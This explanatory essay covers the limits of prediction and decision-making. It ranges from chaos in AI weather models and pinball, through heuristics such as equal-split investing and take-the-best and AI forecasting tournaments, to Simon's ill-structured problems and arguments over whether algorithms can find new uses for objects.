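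Physical models still outperform AI models in some comparisons. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) found that a physical ensemble predicted UK temperatures better than an AI ensemble at every lead time except day five, and that a blend of the two beat both throughout. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that, before statistical correction, ECMWF's physical forecasts for individual weather stations were better than AI forecasts in all three regions and at every lead time. In one set of comparisons, though, only 16% of stations showed a significant difference by day ten.

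Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite evidence that physical models forecast record-breaking extremes better than neural networks do. This is a case of distribution shift, since such events are unlike those a network learned from. The networks' weakness on extremes is more serious than a slightly worse average score, because people most need warning of extreme events.

### The missing butterfly

The machine-learned models forecast well, but they don't seem to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, first showed this with the model Pangu-Weather. They started several forecasts with differences a thousandth the size of today's measurement errors. In the physical model, the differences grew very rapidly within hours. In Pangu they grew slowly, and after three days the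 variance in the winds was about 100,000 times too small. But when the initial differences were as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu's error growth was mostly realistic.

In 2026 Selz and Craig tested six AI models and found that none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. Others showed fast early error growth and a limit on how far ahead forecasts could reach, but numerical noise had caused both. For two models, the noise disappeared when the experimenters ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Chen and colleagues examined four AI ensembles and found that errors spread to larger scales over time but again lacked the fast initial growth at small scales.

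Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the absence of the butterfly effect helps explain why the forecasts are so good. Pangu consists of four networks, with time steps of 24, six, three and one hours. On a common measure of usefulness, the 24-hour network's forecasts remained skilful for 9.3 days, with no sign of the butterfly effect. The one-hour network's errors grew much more like the physical model's, but its forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days.

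Their explanation is that the training data leave out small, fast motions. The network can learn how these motions affect large weather systems on average, without following each one and picking up its rapidly growing errors. They tested this on a simplified system with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones, for which they could give a network complete data. The network trained on all the variables showed butterfly-like error growth, and its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

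The comparison between Pangu's networks is harder to interpret, because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day as the 24-hour network. Its errors have more chances to build up, which may explain part of its poor performance. The experiment on the simplified system is stronger evidence, because it also varied which variables the network learned from. If the explanation is right, an agent can sometimes predict a messy system better by ignoring detail it can't use. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the missing detail may still matter for extremes and for long-term climate.

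### Skill beyond 30 days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, another machine-learned model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they did the following:

1. They ran a two-day forecast and compared it with what had actually happened.
2. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and made those changes.
3. They repeated this many times, and then extended the forecast by a few days and started again, until it covered 14 days.

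The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, the process was extended to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, and their skill was statistically detectable for 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. The 27.5 days of useful skill fall within the 32 days to which Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting states. The forecasts they fitted to 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30, but a forecast corrected to match day 14 is much like a new forecast that starts on day 14, so this doesn't show that a forecaster could predict the weather a month ahead. Vonich and Hakim say that finding such starting states in real time remains an open question.

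They argue that if a model can follow the real weather for a month from some starting state, large weather systems in the real atmosphere are probably predictable for at least that long, and errors in small motions may affect those systems only weakly. Selz and Craig would draw a different conclusion, since they think AI models make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

The changes to the starting state may also have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both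 models' forecasts. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the changes correct real errors in the measured weather. Two weeks may therefore be too low a limit for large weather systems, but the evidence doesn't yet settle this.

### The limit for any predictor

The research group AI Impacts has studied what chaos implies for very capable AI. Its simplest example is a game of pinball, described in Heninger (2023), *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others.

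Suppose the ball is slightly off course when it hits a disk. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets it at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2, or 5. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of at least 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million. An error that started at the width of an atom has then grown to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

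Someone who can locate the ball to within a millimetre loses track of it after about two bounces. A machine with atomic precision would be ten million times more accurate, but could track the ball for only ten more bounces. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better than that, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that even a superintelligence, which they define as a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics, could not be omniscient. This limits how far a machine could surpass people at some tasks, but it doesn't stop a machine from matching them, because chaos also limits human weather forecasters and pinball players.

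Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons can behave chaotically, which might make one route to AGI, copying a whole brain in a computer, extremely difficult or even impossible. A model that simplified such neurons would lose detail that later affects the whole brain. But they treat copying a brain as an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, so other routes may be easier. A machine with human abilities also doesn't have to do exactly what a particular person would have done, just as a useful climate model doesn't have to predict next July's storms.

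### Acting without a long forecast

Some people are much better at pinball than others, although no one can predict 12 bounces. Heninger explains that experts catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where it moves chaotically. He presents this as a way of coping with a limit on skill. A LessWrong reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* replied that control usually involves avoiding chaotic situations. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, also on LessWrong, suggested asking a machine for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

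Feedback is another way to manage without a long forecast. Suppose someone is balancing a broom on her hand, and any tilt doubles every half second unless she corrects it. If she looked once, measured the tilt to within a thousandth of a degree, and planned all her movements from that, her error would reach 1 degree after five seconds and about 33 degrees after seven and a half. If she instead looks every half second and corrects the tilt to within 1 degree, the tilt never exceeds 2 degrees, however long she continues. She needs to predict only half a second ahead, and her measurements can be a thousand times less precise.

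A hospital ward relies partly on feedback. A nurse can't forecast a patient's temperature for next week, but she can check it every few hours and change the treatment. For this to work, she has to notice a problem before it grows too large, and she needs a treatment strong and fast enough to correct it. Feedback is much less useful when a mistake is permanent or its effects take years to appear.

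Sometimes the agent can't influence the system at all. Nobody can steer a hurricane, but a town can evacuate if it has three days' warning, and it can build a sea wall without knowing when a storm will come.

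## Dividing savings and forecasting events: deciding without known probabilities

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check that figure against thousands of earlier forecasts. Someone deciding how to invest her savings for the next 30 years has much less evidence to use, and someone wondering whether a war will break out may have nothing comparable.

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). People face risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty when they don't. In one of Knight's examples, a champagne producer knows roughly what share of his bottles will burst, so he can treat the loss as a regular cost. The founder of a new kind of business can't estimate losses this way, because there are no similar businesses to count.

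In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if she had a probability for every event and chose the action with the best average result. On this view, an agent that isn't given probabilities can always supply its own. But Savage meant his theory for "small worlds", where the agent can list in advance everything that might happen and what each action would lead to. He thought nobody could plan a picnic or play chess strictly by the theory. Chess has too many positions to examine, and nobody can list everything that might happen at a picnic. Someone whose probabilities are perfectly consistent can also be wrong about almost everything.

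An agent without reliable probabilities has to use heuristics. Investment gives a reason to think these may not be much worse than optimising.

### An equal split against optimised portfolios

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to find the mix of assets with the highest average return for a given amount of variation. To use his method, an investor needs each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets this comes to 350 numbers, which she has to estimate from past returns. A much simpler rule, called 1/N, is to put an equal share of the money into each of the N assets, which requires no data.

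DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data. Several of the models included corrections for errors in the estimates. The comparison used returns from after the period on which each model had based its estimates, and judged the portfolios in three ways:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies;
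- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky one;
- turnover, or how much buying and selling the strategy requires.

None of the 14 models was consistently better than the equal split on any of these measures. The gain from optimising was smaller than the loss from errors in the estimates. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that optimisation would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The US stock market dates only from the 1790s, and companies and economies change completely over such periods.

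Other researchers have found settings in which optimisation beats the equal split. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that optimised portfolios had done badly because average returns were estimated from short recent periods. With longer records, or even rough but plausible guesses, the optimised portfolios did better than the equal split. The trade magazine Benefits Canada cites their article and similarly complains that the equal split fails to use essential investment knowledge. *1/N and long run optimal portfolios* added bonds and real estate to the available assets and found that investors with horizons of a year or more would on average have gained by optimising. In China's stock market, optimised portfolios remained profitable after trading costs if the investor could not bet against any share, but without that restriction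 the costs removed almost all the profit.

Still, a later replication of the original study found that changing the length of the data or the holding period was not enough to beat the equal split consistently. The equal split seems to do best with many assets and short records, and worse when the investor has better information than recent returns provide.

The equal split still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the N assets. A saver who divides her money equally among the funds in a pension plan will have 90% in shares if the plan offers nine share funds and one bond fund, but 10% if it offers one share fund and nine bond funds.

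### How ignoring information can help

Why would a rule that uses no data do as well as one that uses all of it? Statisticians split a prediction method's average squared error into three parts:

average squared error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the method's average prediction across all the samples of data it might have received. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in the outcome that no method can predict from the data.

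Suppose one fund returns 5% a year on average and another 7%. Their returns vary independently of each other, each with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A careful investor predicts each fund's return from that fund's own record. A lazy investor treats the funds as identical and uses the average of both records for each. Her predictions average 6%, a bias of one percentage point for each fund, but each prediction uses twice as much data, which halves its variance.

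| Data and method | Bias<sup>2</sup> | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years, separate records | 0 | 22.5 | 225 | 247.5 |
| 10 years, pooled records | 1 | 11.3 | 225 | 237.3 |
| 200 years, separate records | 0 | 1.1 | 225 | 226.1 |
| 200 years, pooled records | 1 | 0.6 | 225 | 226.6 |

With ten years of data, the lazy investor predicts better, and the careful one overtakes her only after about 113 years. If the funds returned 5% and 25% instead, the lazy investor's squared bias would be 100, and the careful one would be ahead by the second year. So whether ignoring a difference improves predictions depends on how large the difference is and how much data there is. Most of the error is noise, which neither investor can reduce.

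The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have used the same reasoning to explain a heuristic called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person considers one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable. If only one of the cities is a capital, she picks it and stops. Otherwise she moves on to the next clue, such as whether a city has a top football team. On many real data sets, this rule has matched or beaten statistical methods that weigh all the clues together. It does well when data are scarce, or when each clue matters more than all the later ones combined. If three clues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the last two can never outweigh the first, so a person who stops at the first difference makes the same choice as one who adds everything up.

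Discarding information is still no better than using it well. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that take-the-best is an extreme case of Bayesian reasoning, in which the starting assumptions are so strong that the data can't change them. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, and in their simulations the methods in between did best. A method in between is also best for the two funds. With ten years of data, the best prediction for each fund is the pooled average moved about 8% of the way towards the fund's own record. An investor would need to know the true averages to calculate that figure, but she loses very little by ignoring the difference between the funds completely.

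### Ecological rationality and resource-rational analysis

Gigerenzer calls his general view ecological rationality. He judges a method by how well it achieves a person's goals in a particular environment. In the standard theory of rational choice, by contrast, a decision is rational if it follows from consistent preferences and beliefs, whatever the setting. Researchers who take Gigerenzer's approach look for features of an environment, such as scarce data, that make one rule more accurate than another.

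Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths take a different approach in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask which heuristic would be best for a particular mind in a particular environment, once the cost of thinking is included:

h* = arg max<sub>h</sub> (E[u(h)] − E[cost(h)])

Here h is any heuristic the mind can run, u(h) is the value of the result, and the cost is the time and effort spent. E is the average over the situations the agent meets. The idea comes from Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, which means running the best program for a given machine.

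Their approach can explain some apparent errors. When people estimate a quantity by adjusting a number they have just heard, they usually stop too early. Suppose someone's starting number is 16 units off, each adjustment halves the error, each unit of error costs her $1, and each adjustment takes $1.50 worth of effort. Her first three adjustments save $8, $4 and $2. The fourth would save only $1, so she should stop while still two units off.

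Both approaches reject the idea that a rational agent must compute the best action, and both make rationality depend on the environment. They disagree about optimisation. Lieder and Griffiths apply it to the choice of heuristic instead of the agent's actions. Gigerenzer objects that optimisation requires a complete list of outcomes and their probabilities, which nobody has under uncertainty. A researcher who calculates the best heuristic has therefore calculated it for a small world that she constructed. Gigerenzer also rejects the assumption that heuristics always give up accuracy to save effort, because a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one even when thinking takes no effort.

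Lieder and Griffiths have a good answer to the second objection. Their formula can favour a simple rule because it gives better results, however much computation it takes. The first objection is harder to answer, because the calculation is only as good as the model of the environment it uses. But without calculating a best heuristic, researchers can compare only the rules they have thought of, and can't tell how much better another rule might be. An agent can act without settling this dispute, since it may acquire a good heuristic through evolution, training or practice without anyone proving it is the best.

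### Choosing among heuristics

If each heuristic suits only some settings, a general agent needs a way to pick the right one. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn to do this from rewards. In a simplified version of their model, a person starts with two rules, each with 10 points. She adds any reward a rule earns to its points, and she picks each rule with a probability proportional to its points. At first she picks each one half the time. Once one rule has earned 30 points and the other none, she picks the successful rule 80% of the time.

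This is slow, and the person has to start again in each new setting. Lieder and Griffiths suggested in 2017 that people instead learn which features of a problem predict each strategy's accuracy and speed. In one of their experiments, people who knew two ways of sorting a list tended to use one for long, jumbled lists and the other for short or nearly sorted ones. A person who has learned such a pattern can choose sensibly for a list she has never seen.

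Machines can learn this kind of choice too. SATzilla, a program for solving logical puzzles, contains several methods. It measures features of a new puzzle, such as its size, predicts how long each method would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. It won several categories of an international competition in 2007. Most of the puzzles' difficulty remained, but the program avoided wasting hours on the wrong method.

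Critics object that this leads to an infinite regress. If an agent needs a method for choosing a heuristic, it also needs a method for choosing that method, and so on, and it could never begin to act. But an agent doesn't have to deliberate at every level. The person who adds up points, for example, doesn't first decide to learn that way. The regress stops at a process that runs without the agent choosing it, which evolution has supplied in people and engineers can build into a machine.

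Any fixed way of learning that stops the regress also has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. By the No Free Lunch theorem, no such bias is best for all possible worlds. An agent, like a person, can therefore be good at choosing heuristics in environments that resemble the ones that shaped it and bad at it elsewhere.

A more practical difficulty is that learning from rewards takes many similar trials, but elections, wars and new products come one at a time, and each is different from the last.

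### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments show how well people and machines predict such events. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the entrants estimate them, and the organisers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. Most AI entrants are language models inside a program that searches the news and combines several forecasts. They also use heuristics. For example, the forecasting platform Metaculus prompts its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

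Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, if an event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(b / p), where b is the probability the bots gave it and p is the probability the Pros gave it. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros gave it 80%, the bots score about −29. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

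| Season | Bot team's average score | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. Metaculus found overwhelming evidence of the Pros' lead in that quarter's tournament, which had 348 questions. A year later the gap had almost disappeared. In the Spring 2026 tournament, the Pros answered only 99 of the 297 scored questions, so the result is compatible with anything from a Pro lead of about five points to a bot lead of about two.

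Individual Pros still do better than individual bots. In Spring 2026 they would have taken nine of the top ten places in a joint ranking. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they took six in the summer, including the top four. Conditions in the spring tournament were slightly unequal, since the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had only the last hour and a half but could use the latest news.

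The choice of method mattered here too. Metaculus picks the ten bots for its team by their results on questions that the Pros don't answer. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the selected ten. So the bots' success on earlier questions helped predict their success on different ones, even though each event was new.

AI entrants have also begun to win open competitions. An AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, treats such wins as exhibition results rather than strict tests.

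### Parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices. The benchmark originally used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports early scores of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and about 0.122 for the best models, even when the models could see the crowd's forecast.

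The statistician Nate Silver predicted that the gap would last 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* reported a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, though it did worse than the market on a harder set of questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same parity with superforecasters for systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events.

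Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams forecast better. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the human forecasts with answers to newer questions, and acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's finding that Pros beat bots by a large margin, but that was no longer true in 2026. A reader of the institute's earlier report thought the comparison was unfair to the machines because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd.

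Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying the market. The institute gives them the current market price for market questions, and one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. Of those with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none demonstrably beat it. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest, but the superforecasters' median didn't beat the price either.

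If most of a good heuristic's remaining error is noise, no agent can do much better. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. One of those models used little more than home advantage and each team's win-loss record. The essay still gives about 70% odds that AI will go far beyond top humans. It argues that leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so sport makes prediction look harder to improve than it is elsewhere. A limit on forecasting would not stop a machine from matching people.

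The tournaments leave out much of what a decision maker needs. She wants to know what will happen if she takes one action instead of another, and AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them. About a year later, experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Tournament questions are also small worlds, because the possible answers, the deadline and the rule for settling each question are fixed in advance. A saver or a hospital manager has to work out for herself which questions to ask and which actions to consider.

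## Designing a house and finding new uses for a screwdriver: problems without a fixed form

An architect designing a house starts with a much less clearly defined problem than someone entering a forecasting tournament. She can't list every shape and material she might use, and neither she nor her client knows exactly what would make the house good. Some critics of AI think no machine can solve ill-structured problems like this, because a program seems to need someone to define the problem first.

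Simon (1973) argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that no clear boundary separates well-structured problems from ill-structured ones, and that computers could deal with both using the kinds of methods AI researchers already had.

### Simon's architect

Simon didn't think anyone could give a formal definition of a well-structured problem. He listed six features that people had proposed, and used the design of a house to show how a problem can lack them.

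| A well-structured problem has | The architect has |
|---|---|
| A definite test for any proposed solution, which a machine could apply | No definite test of a good house |
| A way to describe the starting point, the goal and everything in between | An open-ended range of structures and materials, including ice and camel hides |
| A way to describe every move the solver might consider | Many ways to proceed, such as starting from the floor plan or from the facade |
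| A way to represent anything the solver might learn about the problem | New ideas that keep turning up during the work |
| A completely accurate account of what each action does in the real world | Drawings and models that predict imperfectly (Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked) |
| All of this with a practicable amount of computing and searching | Useful information that appears late, sometimes by accident |

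Few problems meet this standard. A chess player, for example, has to rely on a rough score for each position and rethink her plans whenever her opponent surprises her. Simon concluded that a single move is a fairly well-structured problem but a whole game is not. Even someone proving a theorem in logic may need an analogy that was not part of the original problem. Simon thought it only a slight exaggeration to say that all problems start out ill-structured, and that some become well-structured when somebody formalises them.

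Simon's architect begins with a few facts, such as the size of the family and a budget. The task reminds her of other things she has to settle. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. For the heating, she asks how warm the house must be, how cold the winters get, and how much heat the walls lose. She then has an ordinary calculation to do. She works this way through a series of smaller problems, most of them well-structured by the time she solves them, and never faces the whole ill-structured problem at once.

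The smaller problems can interfere with one another. Suppose the budget is $300,000. The architect chooses large windows for $50,000, allows $30,000 for heating, and expects everything else to cost $200,000. She then finds that the large windows require a $60,000 heating system, which brings the total to $310,000. Smaller windows would cost $35,000 and need only a $40,000 system, so she has to reconsider the windows. Simon acknowledged that a well-organised design process catches the most important conflicts, but that the finished house may still break a requirement the architect satisfied early on and then forgot.

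Simon proposed that a machine could work in the same way. One part would solve the current small problem, while another would recognize familiar features, retrieve relevant knowledge from a large memory, and change the problem accordingly. A robot could also revise its problem when its sensors showed that the world differed from its predictions. Simon found the same pattern in an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About fourteen departments worked on fairly well-structured parts, such as the engines and the guns, and then met to settle the conflicts.

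Simon's account of how a machine could design a house is plausible, but he did not demonstrate it. He admitted that researchers had little experience with large stores of knowledge, and he left out how a machine would understand language or recognise what it sees. His one small working example was a program he had built with John Hayes, which read the instructions for simple puzzles in ordinary English and turned them into a form another program could solve.

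In the 1970s, the program by Hayes and Simon handled easy cases of something that the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger says algorithms cannot do. P2P Foundation's *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities* quotes him as writing that they "cannot turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones" and that living beings will always have to do this for them. Jaeger could correctly answer that a written puzzle is already nearly well-defined, but then the disagreement is about how far such programs can go.

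Simon's conclusion that AI needed no new kinds of method now looks half right. A modern language model can recall relevant knowledge, divide a task into parts and look things up as it works, much as he suggested. But its knowledge comes from training a neural network on an enormous amount of text, which is very different from the methods he described.

### The General Problem Solver and the frame problem

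The program that solved the puzzles was of a type Simon knew well. In the late 1950s he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Before it could start, someone had to give it:

- a description of the goal, or a test for recognising it;
- terms for describing the situation at each stage;
- a set of actions, with the conditions under which each is possible;
- a set of differences between situations, with tests for detecting them;
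- a table showing which actions reduce which differences.

Suppose a woman in Leeds has a meeting in London. The General Problem Solver (GPS) would look up long distances in its table, which would list taking a train. Taking a train requires being at the station, so GPS would make getting there a subgoal, for which the table would list walking. The table could not list holding the meeting by telephone unless somebody had included telephones.

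Funke (2021), a psychologist, concludes in *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems* that GPS was a "special" problem solver, which could solve well-defined problems but not ill-defined ones. Funke points out that real problems often have no clear goal and more than one solution, that people have to search for the information they need, and that the situation may change while they are thinking. Partly in response to this weakness, Simon proposed in 1973 to put a program like GPS inside a larger system that would supply and revise its problems. The failure of GPS alone doesn't refute that proposal, but it does show how much it depends on the part of the system that identifies what is relevant.

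The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that nobody could reduce deciding what matters in a situation to rules. A traveller can usually ignore the colour of a train, but not if the colour shows which line it is on. A programmer could add a rule for that exception, but the new rule will have exceptions too, and the program will need further rules for when each one applies. People don't seem to get stuck this way. They see at once that some things matter and never consider most of the others.

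This difficulty is often called the frame problem, though the name originally meant something narrower. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how to describe in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Moving a cup doesn't change the colour of the walls, but a program that reasons only from stated facts has to be told so. With 50 actions and 100 facts, a programmer might have to write almost 5,000 statements about what stays the same.

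Dreyfus had a strong case against programs that rely on handwritten rules, but it doesn't show that no machine can judge relevance. Engineers don't give a neural network rules for what matters in each situation. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how much each part of the input affects the output. The regress of rules ends as the regress of methods for choosing a heuristic does, with a process that runs without needing another rule. Dreyfus could still doubt that training on text gives a machine the sense of relevance that people get from having bodies and needs, but that doubt is about how well a trained machine copes, which researchers can test.

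### The argument from the screwdriver

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) makes a more ambitious argument. It begins with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers an agent with goals. For example, a step lets someone climb, and a locked door keeps her out.

A screwdriver is made for turning screws, but someone can also use it to open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a wine rack, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can know all of an object's uses in advance, because new uses appear as people acquire new goals, skills and tools. They don't claim that the uses are infinite. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another. For example, someone who knows that an engine block can hold down paper can't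 deduce from this that it can crack a coconut.

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence must be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list an object's uses in advance or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can work only with the objects, properties and relations in its starting description of the world, and with whatever it can derive from them.
4. An algorithm therefore can't find a truly new use.
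5. Organisms can, because they have goals of their own.
6. So no algorithm can be a general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues limit their conclusion to machines that run algorithms, and leave open whether a general intelligence could be built from living cells. The first step of their argument is reasonable, since someone who could never improvise would be poor at many ordinary jobs, and the second step is also plausible. How strong the argument is depends largely on what it is supposed to imply.

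### Does acting well require a full list?

A plumber with a screwdriver and a jammed valve needs only one use of the screwdriver that works, so she doesn't go through every possible use. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) describes how people manage in a world where the possible actions are practically unlimited. They rely on incomplete models that are good enough for the purpose, explore when they are unsure, and apply what they know about one object, such as a cup, to similar ones, such as a bowl. None of this requires a complete list of possible actions, and if it did, people couldn't improvise either.

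Programs, like people, don't need a complete list of possibilities to find a new one. Nobody can list every sentence that people might want to write, but a program can still write a sentence that nobody has written before by producing one candidate at a time. Likewise, a machine looking for a way to open a coconut could think of a possible tool, predict what would happen, and try it.

Roli and colleagues accept that a program could find the coconut use if it knew that the engine block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable objects break when hit against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. So although the paperweight use doesn't imply the coconut use, both follow from the block's physical properties and some general knowledge. Roli and colleagues object that the program would not be discovering anything new, because its starting description would already imply the answer. But a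 person who has cracked nuts on a stone has the same knowledge, so by that standard they wouldn't be discovering anything new either.

Their best example is a robot with no such knowledge that has to open a coconut, and the only tool available is an engine block. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and find that it is hard and sharp. But it can't know that this property will be useful and that the block's moving left when pushed won't be. If success takes several steps and the early ones bring no visible progress, the robot can't tell whether it is getting closer.

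Suppose, for illustration, that a robot has 20 possible actions at each step, only one sequence works, and each attempt takes ten seconds. A four-step task has 160,000 possible sequences, and the robot could try them all in less than three weeks. An eight-step task has 25.6 billion, which would take over 8,000 years. If the robot could recognise each correct step as it made it, the eight-step task would need at most 160 attempts, or less than half an hour.

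So recognising progress makes an enormous difference, and a robot without the right knowledge may never succeed. But an animal that acted at random would face the same odds. Roli and colleagues cite Caledonian crows, which solve problems in several steps with improvised tools. The crows must have some way of recognising promising steps, whether from evolution or from experience. Roli and colleagues attribute the difference between organisms and robots to organisms' having goals and finding meaning in the world. Wanting the inside of a coconut gives an animal a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't tell the animal which property of an engine block will help.

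People may well have better knowledge for this purpose than machines do. Lange and Kording say many machine-learning systems still perform poorly in unfamiliar settings where data are scarce, while people are very good at transferring knowledge between settings. This is a difference in inductive bias, and they describe it to help engineers build machines with biases more like people's.

### Does fixed code fix what a program can represent?

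In the third and most important step, Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a set of Lego bricks. A person can build a huge number of things from the bricks, but only by joining them in the ways their makers allowed. With sticky tape and a knife, she could join them in other ways and cut new shapes, and nobody could list the results in advance. They think organisms can go beyond the given pieces and connections in this way, but algorithms can't.

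This is a fair description of GPS. A planner given only the terms "train" and "station" cannot represent telephones. But other programs are built from elements much smaller than ideas. A camera with 100 pixels, each either black or white, can record about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> different images. The programmer fixes the pixels but doesn't have to define corners, coconuts or engine blocks. A network trained on the images can develop its own internal signal for sharp corners if that helps it predict what will happen. People similarly use old letters to write about new ideas, as Einstein did when he described relative time with an alphabet that dated back thousands of years.

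Roli and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that a learning program's concepts are still predefined implicitly by its design, its training and the score it has to improve. This is partly true. A robot with no microphone won't learn to recognise a cracked engine by its sound, and a badly chosen score can stop a network from learning something useful. But if "predefined" covers everything a program could learn from the world, step 3 no longer implies that the program can't find new uses. A person's senses and brain also restrict which concepts she can form, but nobody concludes from this that she was born with all her ideas.

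They also point to experiments in artificial life. In Avida, a simulation in which small programs compete and reproduce, the programs have evolved to live as parasites and to use new sources of food. But the experimenters had made those sources usable when they set up the simulation, and such simulations always seem to stop producing anything more complex after a while. This is evidence that open-ended evolution is hard to reproduce. It is weaker evidence about robots, because Avida's programs can discover only what the experimenters built into their world, while a robot in a kitchen can come across things its designers never thought of.

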